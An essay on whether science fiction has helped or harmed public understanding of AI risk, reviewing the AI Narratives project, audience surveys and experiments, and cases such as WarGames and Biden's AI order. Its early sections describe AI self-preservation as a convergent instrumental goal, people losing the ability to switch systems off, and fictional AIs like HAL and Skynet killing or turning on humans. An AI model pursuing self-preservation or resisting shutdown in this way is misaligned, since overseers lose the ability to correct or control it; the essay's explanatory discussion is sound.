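# Has science fiction helped or harmed public understanding of AI risk?

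## What the stories show and why people argue about them

Stories about intelligent machines are much older than the machines themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does ordinary work in offices and laboratories, yet people who argue about its dangers still refer to film characters, above all the killer robot of *The Terminator*. Critics think this has done harm. The political scientist Isabella Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that people who take film machines literally get a distorted picture of the technology and overlook what governments and companies already do with it, such as scoring, nudging and surveilling people. Heffernan (2023) goes further in *Orga is not Mecha* and traces the idea that AI could end humanity to fiction. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon defended science fiction in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, describing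 it as "a vast body of thought experiments" about the AI future, which nobody should discard merely because it is fiction.

The two sides often have different dangers in mind. *AI risk* covers all the possible harms of AI, including those that have already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, covers both documented harms and uncertain ones that could be severe. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, through discrimination, fraud, surveillance or job loss. Dillon gives the example of Google's photo app, which in 2015 labelled a picture of an African American woman as a gorilla. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. For example, AI systems might run the power grids, factories and weapons, and people might no longer be able to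 switch them off or regain control of what they run.

*Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, whether or not it has anything like malice. Henrickson (2020) reviewed a book chapter by the researcher Gabriel Recchia that gives a harmless example, in which an AI system lobs a pancake so that it stays in the air as long as possible. This satisfies the system's instructions but doesn't help anyone who wants to eat the pancake. Misalignment could become catastrophic in a more capable system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in which self-preservation is a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning a step that serves almost any aim. A system is better able to finish its task, whatever that is, if nobody shuts it down. If it is also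 skilled at deception, programming and long-term planning, people may be unable to correct the error. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

"Public understanding" is just as vague, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it in three senses. It can mean an accurate picture of the technology, such as knowing that most AI is software without a body. It can mean worry in proportion to the danger. Or it can mean the ability to imagine and discuss possible futures. A filmgoer who wrongly thinks that AI means robots may still worry about as much as the evidence warrants, and may have a good deal to say about what should happen when a machine refuses an order, a question that an engineer who can describe a neural network correctly may never have considered. A story can therefore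 improve one kind of understanding while damaging another.

### From golden servants to Skynet

The oldest known story of something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) starts its short history with this story, in which Hephaestus, the disabled god of metalworking, makes golden handmaidens who can understand, speak and help him in his forge. They do as he wishes, whereas the maker in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) loses control of what he has made. Shelley's creature is flesh, but Isaac Asimov later called the same fear about robots the "Frankenstein complex".

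The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rebel and destroy their creators. Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) recounts that Čapek insisted in a letter that he had imagined biological machines, so the metal body belongs to later versions. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship computer HAL 9000 kills members of its crew. According to Wilks (2019), HAL does so because it works through the consequences and concludes that the crew has to die. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on humanity.

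HAL fits the definition of misaligned AI fairly closely, because its actions can be explained without hatred. Skynet, by contrast, becomes self-aware and turns against humanity. Like HAL, it is software, but most people remember the muscular android it sends to kill.

### The AI Narratives project

The first large research project on how such stories portray AI, and what effects those portrayals have, began in 2017. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran it with the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences. They used "AI narrative" to mean any story, fictional or factual, that portrays intelligent machines, including novels, newspaper articles and advertisements.

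More than 150 experts took part in four workshops. At the first, on 16 May 2017, historians and literary scholars discussed which stories are most common and where they come from. Two weeks later, scientists who had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change discussed what AI researchers could learn from those arguments. The July workshop, on myth and reality, included AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan. At the last, on 3 May 2018, scholars met practitioners, including a graphic artist and people from the BBC and *The Economist*. The Royal Society published the results on 11 December 2018 as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on the English-speaking West and mainly on Britain.

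Its main finding is that the prevalent stories resemble each other. They give machines human bodies, often exaggerated male or female ones, like the Terminator or Ava in *Ex Machina*. Their outcomes are extreme, with AI either abolishing disease and work or enslaving everybody. The range of authors and protagonists is narrow. There are good but less influential exceptions, such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", where humanity depends on a worldwide system that fails, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent distributed AIs govern.

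A book followed, the Leverhulme Centre's *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon. Its sixteen chapters are arranged by period, from Homer to modernism, and then by theme, including slavery, parenthood, mind-uploading and government. Dihal argues in it that tales of machine revolt have little to do with technology and reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". Recchia searched a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles by computer and found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI. But films usually show that loss as malfunctioning circuits or a rebellion, whereas real systems tend to fail more as in the pancake example. He regretted that real failures were so poorly represented. Henrickson admired the scholarship but complained that the book largely restates a familiar view, in which intelligent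 machines are superhuman, or slaves, or both, and always matter in relation to human control.

### Four hopes and their fears

Cave and Dihal offered an explanation for why the stories swing between paradise and ruin in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The wording below draws on *Scary Robots*, for which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later asked a sample of the British public about the eight ideas.

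| Hope | Paired fear | How the one turns into the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy far longer | Inhumanity | Each enhancement replaces more of the person, who ends up more machine than human |
| Ease: AI does the work nobody wants to do | Obsolescence | A machine that can do all the work leaves no need for the worker |
| Gratification: AI supplies pleasure and company on demand | Alienation | People come to prefer the perfect artificial friend to each other |
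| Dominance: AI provides power over others, for defence and security | Uprising | The power that people built to use on their enemies turns on them |

Cave and Dihal wrote that the hopes contain "inherent instabilities", because whatever would fulfil a hope also makes a bad version of it possible. Who has control determines which version comes about. In *The automaton chronicles*, they explained that people want servants, soldiers and lovers that can do everything a person can do and more. Such machines need intellect and agency, which would also let them refuse. Dihal made the same point in a Cambridge lecture.

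That explains the uprising well but the other three fears less well. Obsolescence, alienation and inhumanity do not depend on a rebellion; they arise when the machine works as its buyer intended. The scheme therefore covers more than the famous films, which mostly dramatise the last row of the table. It still omits some AI risks: job loss has a place in it, but biased loan decisions and unreliable systems fit none of the eight headings.

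### Why dystopias win

The 2018 report gives practical reasons why the stories are so alike, and they are convincing because they don't depend on a theory about what audiences secretly want. Film and television need bodies on screen, and an actor playing a robot has a face that viewers can read, while a server rack does not. People also use humans as their model of intelligence, and picture machines that do human jobs as metal versions of the people who did them.

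Plots need conflict, and nothing goes wrong in a perfect world, so writers find utopias notoriously hard to make interesting. The Berlin research cluster SCRIPTS saw this on a small scale when it gave three groups two and a half hours to write plausible futures. The dystopian group's scenario was bleak but remarkably entertaining.

Studios also tend to approve films that resemble past moneymakers, as the director Lana Wachowski complained, and the *Terminator* series was about to reach its sixth instalment when the report came out. Women and people of colour have had less access to training, finance and influential platforms, which keeps the range of authors small. But studios' habit of copying successful films could also speed up change, since one unconventional success would give them a new model.

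Hermann draws a stronger conclusion from the needs of drama. She thinks the drama a writer wants largely determines the kind of AI in the story, whether a humanoid outsider or an almighty system. Most research on AI narratives assumes instead that the technology inspires the stories. If she is right, commercial pressure is not the only obstacle to an accurate film about AI, because writers put the machine in the script to serve the drama.

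### The harms the report predicted

The Royal Society report predicted that both inflated hopes and false fears would cause problems. Inflated hopes lead developers to promise too much, and the public loses confidence when the technology falls short. Meanwhile, research money goes to whatever the stories made prominent. False fears draw debate away from existing problems that are harder to turn into a good story, such as bias in automated decisions, privacy and the robustness of digital infrastructure. They may also put people off useful technology. The stories influence politicians too, either directly or through their voters. The result could be rules that stifle the field, effort wasted on unnecessary regulation, or, where the hopeful stories prevail, no rules at all.

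The case study on nuclear power complicates this. Nuclear power was hyped too. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the American atomic energy chief, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase critics were still quoting decades later. People also feared nuclear power because they associated it with the mushroom cloud. Yet some workshop participants thought that this fear had partly helped, because it made researchers and operators build safety into their working culture. The report accepts that, in general, narratives of extreme fear can get people to consider safety early.

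This is a large concession, because if frightening stories can produce caution before an accident, critics of AI stories have to show that the fear is false or misdirected, not just that the stories are frightening. But the nuclear case gives fiction only limited support. The fear came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later from accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the case studies concentrate on nonfictional narratives. Genetically modified crops are a less encouraging precedent. The public argument about them attracted anger about globalisation and corporate power, and such anger can draw attention away from a technology's actual risks and benefits.

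### How far the report can be trusted

The report is limited evidence about how science fiction affects audiences. It summarises what experts said at four workshops and states that it is not a systematic review of the literature. Nobody in the project showed films to one group and not to another, or compared the beliefs of people who watch science fiction with those of people who do not. The report presents most of the harms as possibilities, and it lists proper studies of press coverage and of fiction's influence on AI researchers as work still to do. The organisers set up the project because they had already identified a gap between the stories and the science, a prevalence of fear and a lack of diversity, and the report reached more or less the same conclusions. Those conclusions may well be correct, but the workshops could not have shown them to be wrong. Nor is a report on Britain, where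 the Terminator is the stock picture for AI, evidence about Japan, where the report's own example is a friendly robot cat.

The report faulted many narratives for dwelling on matters that were "decades if not centuries away" from technological reality, a premise that is now out of date. Many experts shared this view. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, almost all the participants still thought superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, was better suited to fiction. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Androids that pass for people still exist only in films, so it is still fair to object to how often stories give AI a humanoid body, but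 capable, independent machines are no longer too remote to discuss.

Expert opinion about the danger has also changed. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 safety report lists possible loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Critics can still argue that films misrepresent how control would be lost or that they distract audiences from present harms, but the second claim needs evidence from audiences.

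## What surveys and experiments found about audiences

When people explain what AI is, they often mention robots but rarely fiction. In a British survey, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, and 25% talked about robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

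People mention fiction more often when asked other questions. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 11% referred to science fiction (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest about the future of AI and robots, and 50 of them brought up science fiction unprompted (*Envisioning AI futures*, 2026). The three groups differ in age and country, so the figures do not show a trend. Still, they suggest that people can describe AI without referring to films but rely on them when imagining its future.

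Audiences' understanding of AI is patchy. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. About 60% said they understood what counts as AI, yet fewer than half recognised recommendation systems as AI, and more than a third thought wireless networks were AI. Asked for one word to describe AI, 37% chose something like "robot" or "android". Films may have taught them this association, but robots are also easier to notice than software that recommends videos.

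### Which futures worry people

Cave and colleagues also showed the 85% of their 1,078 respondents who had heard of AI one sentence for each of the eight hopes and fears. These respondents rated each sentence on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and the table counts only ratings near either end.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
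| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. Even two scenarios presented as hopes, a perfect artificial friend and smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited.

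Obsolescence and alienation, which need no rebellion, caused the most concern. This doesn't fit the idea that films have taught the public to fear rebellion and little else. Even the sentence for "uprising" didn't mention a revolt, only that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", which someone could believe without knowing the Terminator films. The sentence on obsolescence mentioned both jobs and relationships, so the answers don't show which of these worried people.

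### Do science fiction viewers fear AI more?

Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI, or between watching it and changing one's mind about AI. They surveyed people in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour), and their analysis allowed for differences in age, education, politics and other factors.

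Viewing mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Conversation, by contrast, went with lower support among keen viewers, whose predicted score was 1.77 if they often talked about technology and 2.65 if they never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable, made menacing machines look exaggerated, while conversations dwelt on them. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not know which films people had watched or what they had said to each other. Adding the combinations to the model also explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

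Nader and colleagues also found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

Some accounts of this research make the link sound much stronger. Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed a handful of studies and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear. The most direct figure in their review is from an American survey by Liang and Lee, which found a correlation of 0.06 between exposure to science fiction and fear of robots and AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exposure therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the differences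 in fear. Duan and colleagues also appear to list that survey twice, under different authors, and they cite Nader's figures on jobs and surveillance without mentioning that Nader found no link to world takeover.

Even a strong correlation couldn't show that films caused the fear. People who already distrust machines may seek out films about dangerous machines, or avoid them. Age and education can influence both what people watch and what they think of technology. Interviewing the same people twice helps to establish what came first, but only for the months between interviews. If seeing *The Terminator* at fourteen influenced someone's views, that influence would already be part of the baseline at the first interview.

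Whether people believe what they watch may matter more. Nader and colleagues compared 455 people who thought entertainment media depicted AI realistically with 175 who did not. Among the believers, 24% thought AI could take over the world, against 19% of the doubters, a small gap for groups of that size. But believers were less likely, by a wider margin, to think AI could replace human jobs (54% against 69%), and the figures for surveillance were similar (45% against 59%).

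Respondents who trusted fiction were less aware of AI's present harms, which seems to fit what critics of the films fear. But they were also far more optimistic about AI's future, which would be surprising if stories about killer robots had shaped their views. They may have been thinking of friendlier machines, since more people across the whole survey associated AI in entertainment with helpful robots than with killer ones.

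### What happens when researchers choose the pictures

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees what, so people's own taste in films can't explain the result. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used an experiment to study framing, the presentation of a subject so that one aspect or interpretation stands out. Brewer and colleagues later followed up the same 1,936 Americans, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

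Everyone read a short definition of AI. They were then randomly assigned to read a hopeful sentence about solving the world's problems, a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. They were also randomly assigned to one of four picture conditions: symbols of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri; real household robots; Skynet's logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film; or no pictures.

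The texts made a small difference to support, which was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the warning. Neither figure differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence. The pictures made no difference on average and had an effect only in combination with the texts. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the film villains accompanied the warning, and highest, at 2.70, when Alexa and Siri accompanied the hopeful sentence. Even the lowest score was slightly more favourable than the midpoint. Bingaman and colleagues think that people may not know what a picture of a film robot is meant to convey about AI until a text states it.

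The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied opinions about weapons that select and attack targets without human control, a subject on which campaigners already borrow from films. They described their experiment, with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, on the website Good Authority. Some people read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots", but the label made no difference, as in an earlier survey by Carpenter. Half the sample gave their opinions after answering questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half gave theirs first. Being reminded of science fiction had no overall effect either.

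However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. The link between viewing and opposition is another correlation, because the study did not control how much science fiction people had seen. The researchers set the order of the questions, so the effect of order is better evidence that thinking about films can harden opinion among fans. Most other people gave reasons unrelated to fiction, and Young and Carpenter concluded that they feared the weapons themselves.

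Both experiments used only reminders of films, but for *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a full film. Of the 56 students in the analysis, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, and 27 watched a science fiction comedy without robots. The students who saw the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what such robots do, scoring about one point higher than the others on a five-point scale, and the difference was just as large two weeks later. But they were no more willing overall to use one.

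Appel and colleagues argue that the film worked indirectly, because students with a clearer idea of the robots found them more compatible with their own principles, and students who found them more compatible were more willing to use them. The experiment randomly assigned who saw the film but not who found care robots compatible with their principles, so that part of the argument is weaker. The students also rated their own clarity, and nobody checked whether their idea of the robots was correct, though a film can leave viewers with a vivid and confident misunderstanding. Because the experiment had so few students and used a film about a friendly robot, it provides little evidence about the effects of *The Terminator*.

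None of these experiments can measure what decades of viewing have done. The people who were not shown a picture of Skynet had probably still met it for years in films, jokes and newspaper illustrations, so the comparison measured only the effect of one more image. If films have had a large effect on nearly everybody, an experiment of this kind would miss it. One of the Budapest students told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." In a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found that positive and negative texts barely moved participants' opinions on AI, although their answers suggested that killer robots from entertainment had given them a foundation for understanding it.

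### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter therefore asked instead what fiction allows people to imagine. They had students describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students expected. The students were aged 19 to 23 and studied non-technical subjects. Three-quarters didn't like science fiction.

Students interviewed about AI found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones, a pattern Vicsek and Pinter call the *imagination gap*. One student described robots ruling as dictators while people hid in small settlements, and added that the idea probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another just said "Like the Matrix!" without elaborating. The good futures were mostly short and vague, and they changed society much less, with improvements such as better healthcare or robots that did the dishes. Only a few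 students could name a film that helped them imagine a good future.

They attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories rather than a lack of hope. Some of the students agreed, pointing out that there were far more films about things going wrong. But the interviews can't rule out a simpler explanation, that disasters are easier to narrate whatever people have watched. Professional writers struggle with utopias too. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give people good utopian fiction and see whether the futures they imagined improved.

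Most students thought science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, while six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. A few became more hopeful about AI because they found the films so negative. If films frighten some viewers and make others more hopeful, surveys could show an average effect of zero even though the films affected both groups.

The students generally placed the terrible futures 100 to 200 years away. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates, but the students gave even later ones. Someone who thinks this way can accept that a danger is real and see no reason to do anything about it. By contrast, a participant in one of Nader's focus groups rejected the film version of doomsday but thought it much more likely that a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another"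 would destroy the world by accident while optimising some product. That is close to what researchers mean by misaligned AI, and it came up in a discussion that had started with clips from *Terminator 2*.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. They did not test this, and there is little other evidence for it. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study about AI in healthcare, one participant recalled first encountering AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem "a fantasy world". In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, support for AI was lowest when a warning appeared with a picture of the Terminator. If anything, this is evidence against the idea, since support should have held up if the picture made the warning look silly. But the researchers asked whether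 people supported AI, not whether they believed the warning, so the question is still open.

### Does catastrophe distract people from present harms?

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome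 would be.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Even people who had just read about human extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result did hint that catastrophe headlines might distract readers from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and did not find the effect again. In the first experiment, the same kind of headline had slightly increased the belief that AI could cause present harms.

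This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about films, because headlines are short and presented as fact, while films last about two hours and are presented as fiction. It also covers only individual opinions. A person can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time, so either could neglect present harms even if no reader or voter did.

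### Astro Boy and the Terminator

According to a popular explanation, the Japanese love robots and Americans fear them because Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, Osamu Tezuka's kind and brave robot boy, while Americans grew up with the Terminator.

Japanese attitudes towards robots are less warm than the cliché suggests. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries about their negative feelings towards robots. The Japanese were not especially positive. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, although Hollywood films are familiar in both countries. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample does not represent whole nations. In *Does Japan really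 have robot mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university and found that both groups associated weapons more readily with robots than with humans.

Where countries differ, factors other than fiction may explain it. In countries where wages rose as new machines arrived, people may expect AI to make them richer. Trust in the people in charge probably matters too. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some blamed companies and politicians for never listening. Among the Americans Brewer and colleagues surveyed, deference to scientific authority was clearly linked to support for AI, while science fiction viewing was not. Experience may also matter, since people in Bartneck's study who had interacted with an Aibo felt more positive about robots.

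To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would need to compare countries with similar economies, governments and experience of AI but different films. Hollywood's reach makes such countries hard to find. Vicsek and Pinter heard no references to Hungarian science fiction in their 60 interviews.

Old films explain recent changes in concern even less well, because the films have stayed the same. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half their students in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024–25. Many in the first group had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. The second group had used tools such as ChatGPT and relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, and some worried that AI was already moving into art,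 which the earlier students had thought safe for the foreseeable future.

Both groups could have seen *The Terminator*, so the film alone can't explain the difference between them. It could still influence how people interpret a new development. Some of the later students thought that using ChatGPT had shown the films to be exaggerated. Others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently, and found the old plots more believable.

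## How fiction has reached newsrooms, governments, AI companies and campaigners

A film could matter a great deal without changing most viewers' opinions if it impressed an editor, a president or the head of an AI company. Evidence about such people is mostly anecdotal. Researchers can't run controlled experiments on how a film affects a government, so they depend on witnesses' memories and on the documents that followed.

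### Pictures in the news

Fiction's influence is easier to trace in newsrooms than in governments, AI companies or campaign groups, because researchers can count what newsrooms print. Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale threats. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that when the institute first started warning about AI, all the press coverage of its work came with a picture of the Terminator.

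The German press illustrates AI quite differently. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) coded the objects in 818 images from articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release. People made up 44% of the objects in the first period and 45% in the second, usually because the article was about them. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

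Robots made up a smaller share of the AI images in the later period, but their number rose from about 35 to 67 because the papers printed more than four times as many AI images overall. Nearly all of the later robots had human form. A regular reader would have seen more robots than before, along with many more pictures of other things.

Zhai and colleagues, whose work Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues summarise, used software to analyse images in news articles from the website AI Topics. They found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. This result and the German one can both be true. The periods overlap only in 2019, before chatbots gave picture editors another subject, and the German sample covers only the serious national press. The two teams also used different categories, and the German team counted every scientist or manager who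 appeared in a photograph. A smaller comparison by Kong helps to reconcile the results. People appeared in 72% of the AI images in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, but pictures of the AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot.

None of these counts directly tests Javorsky's complaint. She was describing early coverage of one group's warnings, and an editor has more reason to choose Skynet for an article about human extinction than for one about translation software. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner argues that such choices are almost unavoidable, because people judge a new problem by whatever examples come to mind, and history has few examples of a technology threatening to end the world. He points out that experts also draw on fiction, as the investor Ian Hogarth did with *Jurassic Park* in an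 essay warning about AI.

### Two presidents and a parliament

The best-documented case of a film influencing policy began on 4 June 1983, when Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan described the plot to members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Reagan's question led to a series of studies, and 15 months later he signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security. Kaplan (2016) reconstructed these events in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

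The government's specialists learned nothing new from the film. In 1967 the engineer Willis Ware had warned that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared computer network. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, the chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superior not to burden the project with a security requirement. Part of the problem had reached the White House by 1976, when a presidential directive addressed the protection of telecommunications, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

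Ware also advised the film's writers, who doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open. His warning reached a president through the film, 16 years after he first gave it. *WarGames* prompted the president's question and probably brought the directive forward, but Vessey could answer within a week only because people in the Pentagon had been worrying about the problem for years.

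The results were mixed. The directive put the National Security Agency, which was legally barred from spying on Americans, in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's own. Congress then passed a law overriding it. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), lawmakers also watched clips of the film at hearings on hacking and passed a law that later evolved into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. These measures all concerned the film's computer break-in, while the half of the plot about a military AI that almost starts a war had no comparable effect on policy.

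Reagan also drew on science fiction for his missile shield, with worse results. New America traces language in the 1983 "Star Wars" speech, in which he proposed the shield, to reports by a council of writers and aerospace professionals led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. The government spent billions of dollars on the shield and got very little for it. Reagan had asked his general whether the story in *WarGames* was plausible, but he consulted his own experts little, if at all, before announcing the shield. That may explain the different results, since experts had helped with both the film and the council's reports.

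Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) carried the agency's report on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days later, another article in Fortune (2023) said the film had "helped inspire" the order, a stronger claim than Reed's.

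The timing counts against the claim that the film prompted Biden's executive order on AI. Biden was already discussing AI with civil society groups in June 2023, before the film opened in July. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed it at two meetings. He had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. The order required leading developers to share safety test results, which might address fears of an AI like the film's Entity, but it also covered the labelling of AI-generated content, consumer protection and civil rights. The Associated Press traced the labelling to Biden's worry about fake images and sounds. The film probably reinforced a concern he already had. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

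The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot. It then states that Asimov's laws of robotics must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn the laws into machine code. Members passed the resolution, which made recommendations to the European Commission, by 451 votes to 138.

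The resolution's most contested idea was a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that more than 150 experts told the Commission the proposal rested on a view of robots "distorted by science fiction" and by sensational press announcements. According to Agence Europe, Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for the resolution, replied that she had only asked the Commission to analyse what such a status would involve.

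The experts reasonably criticised the exaggerated robots, but literary references in a preamble don't show where a legal idea came from. The resolution's stated reason for concern about liability is that, if a robot makes its own decisions, a court may be unable to establish who should pay for the damage. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because courts could hold the people who build, maintain or control them liable. If science fiction did mislead the members in 2017, they corrected the mistake before it became law.

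Some critics claim a much broader influence. The Royal Society report had predicted that false fears would lead to bad regulation, and one legal argument applies this to proposals for pausing or licensing advanced AI. According to this argument, decades of stories about murderous computers have taught audiences to see AI negatively, and policymakers should allow for this distortion before they act. The other objections are that a pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licences may stifle innovation. These two objections are serious, but neither depends on fiction having influenced anyone. To show that fiction distorted policy, critics need to point to a law that would have been different without it.

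Examples of fiction influencing lawmakers are hard to find. *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a senator who brought up the film *Armageddon* at a 2013 hearing on threats from space. An expert witness at the hearing explained that the film was wrong about how to deal with an asteroid. The Bull Moose Project's *States should work with AI, not against it* blames "Hollywood-driven fear" for restrictive state laws on AI. But it concedes that AI has invented legal cases and violated people's privacy, which would be reason enough for such laws without any influence from films.

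### The Torment Nexus

Another complaint is that the people who build AI may like the stories too much. In November 2021, shortly after Facebook renamed itself Meta, the humorist Alex Blechman posted a joke about this kind of enthusiasm on Twitter. In it, a science fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company announces that it has finally created the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. Meta's new name referred to the "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which the world outside the virtual one is bleak.

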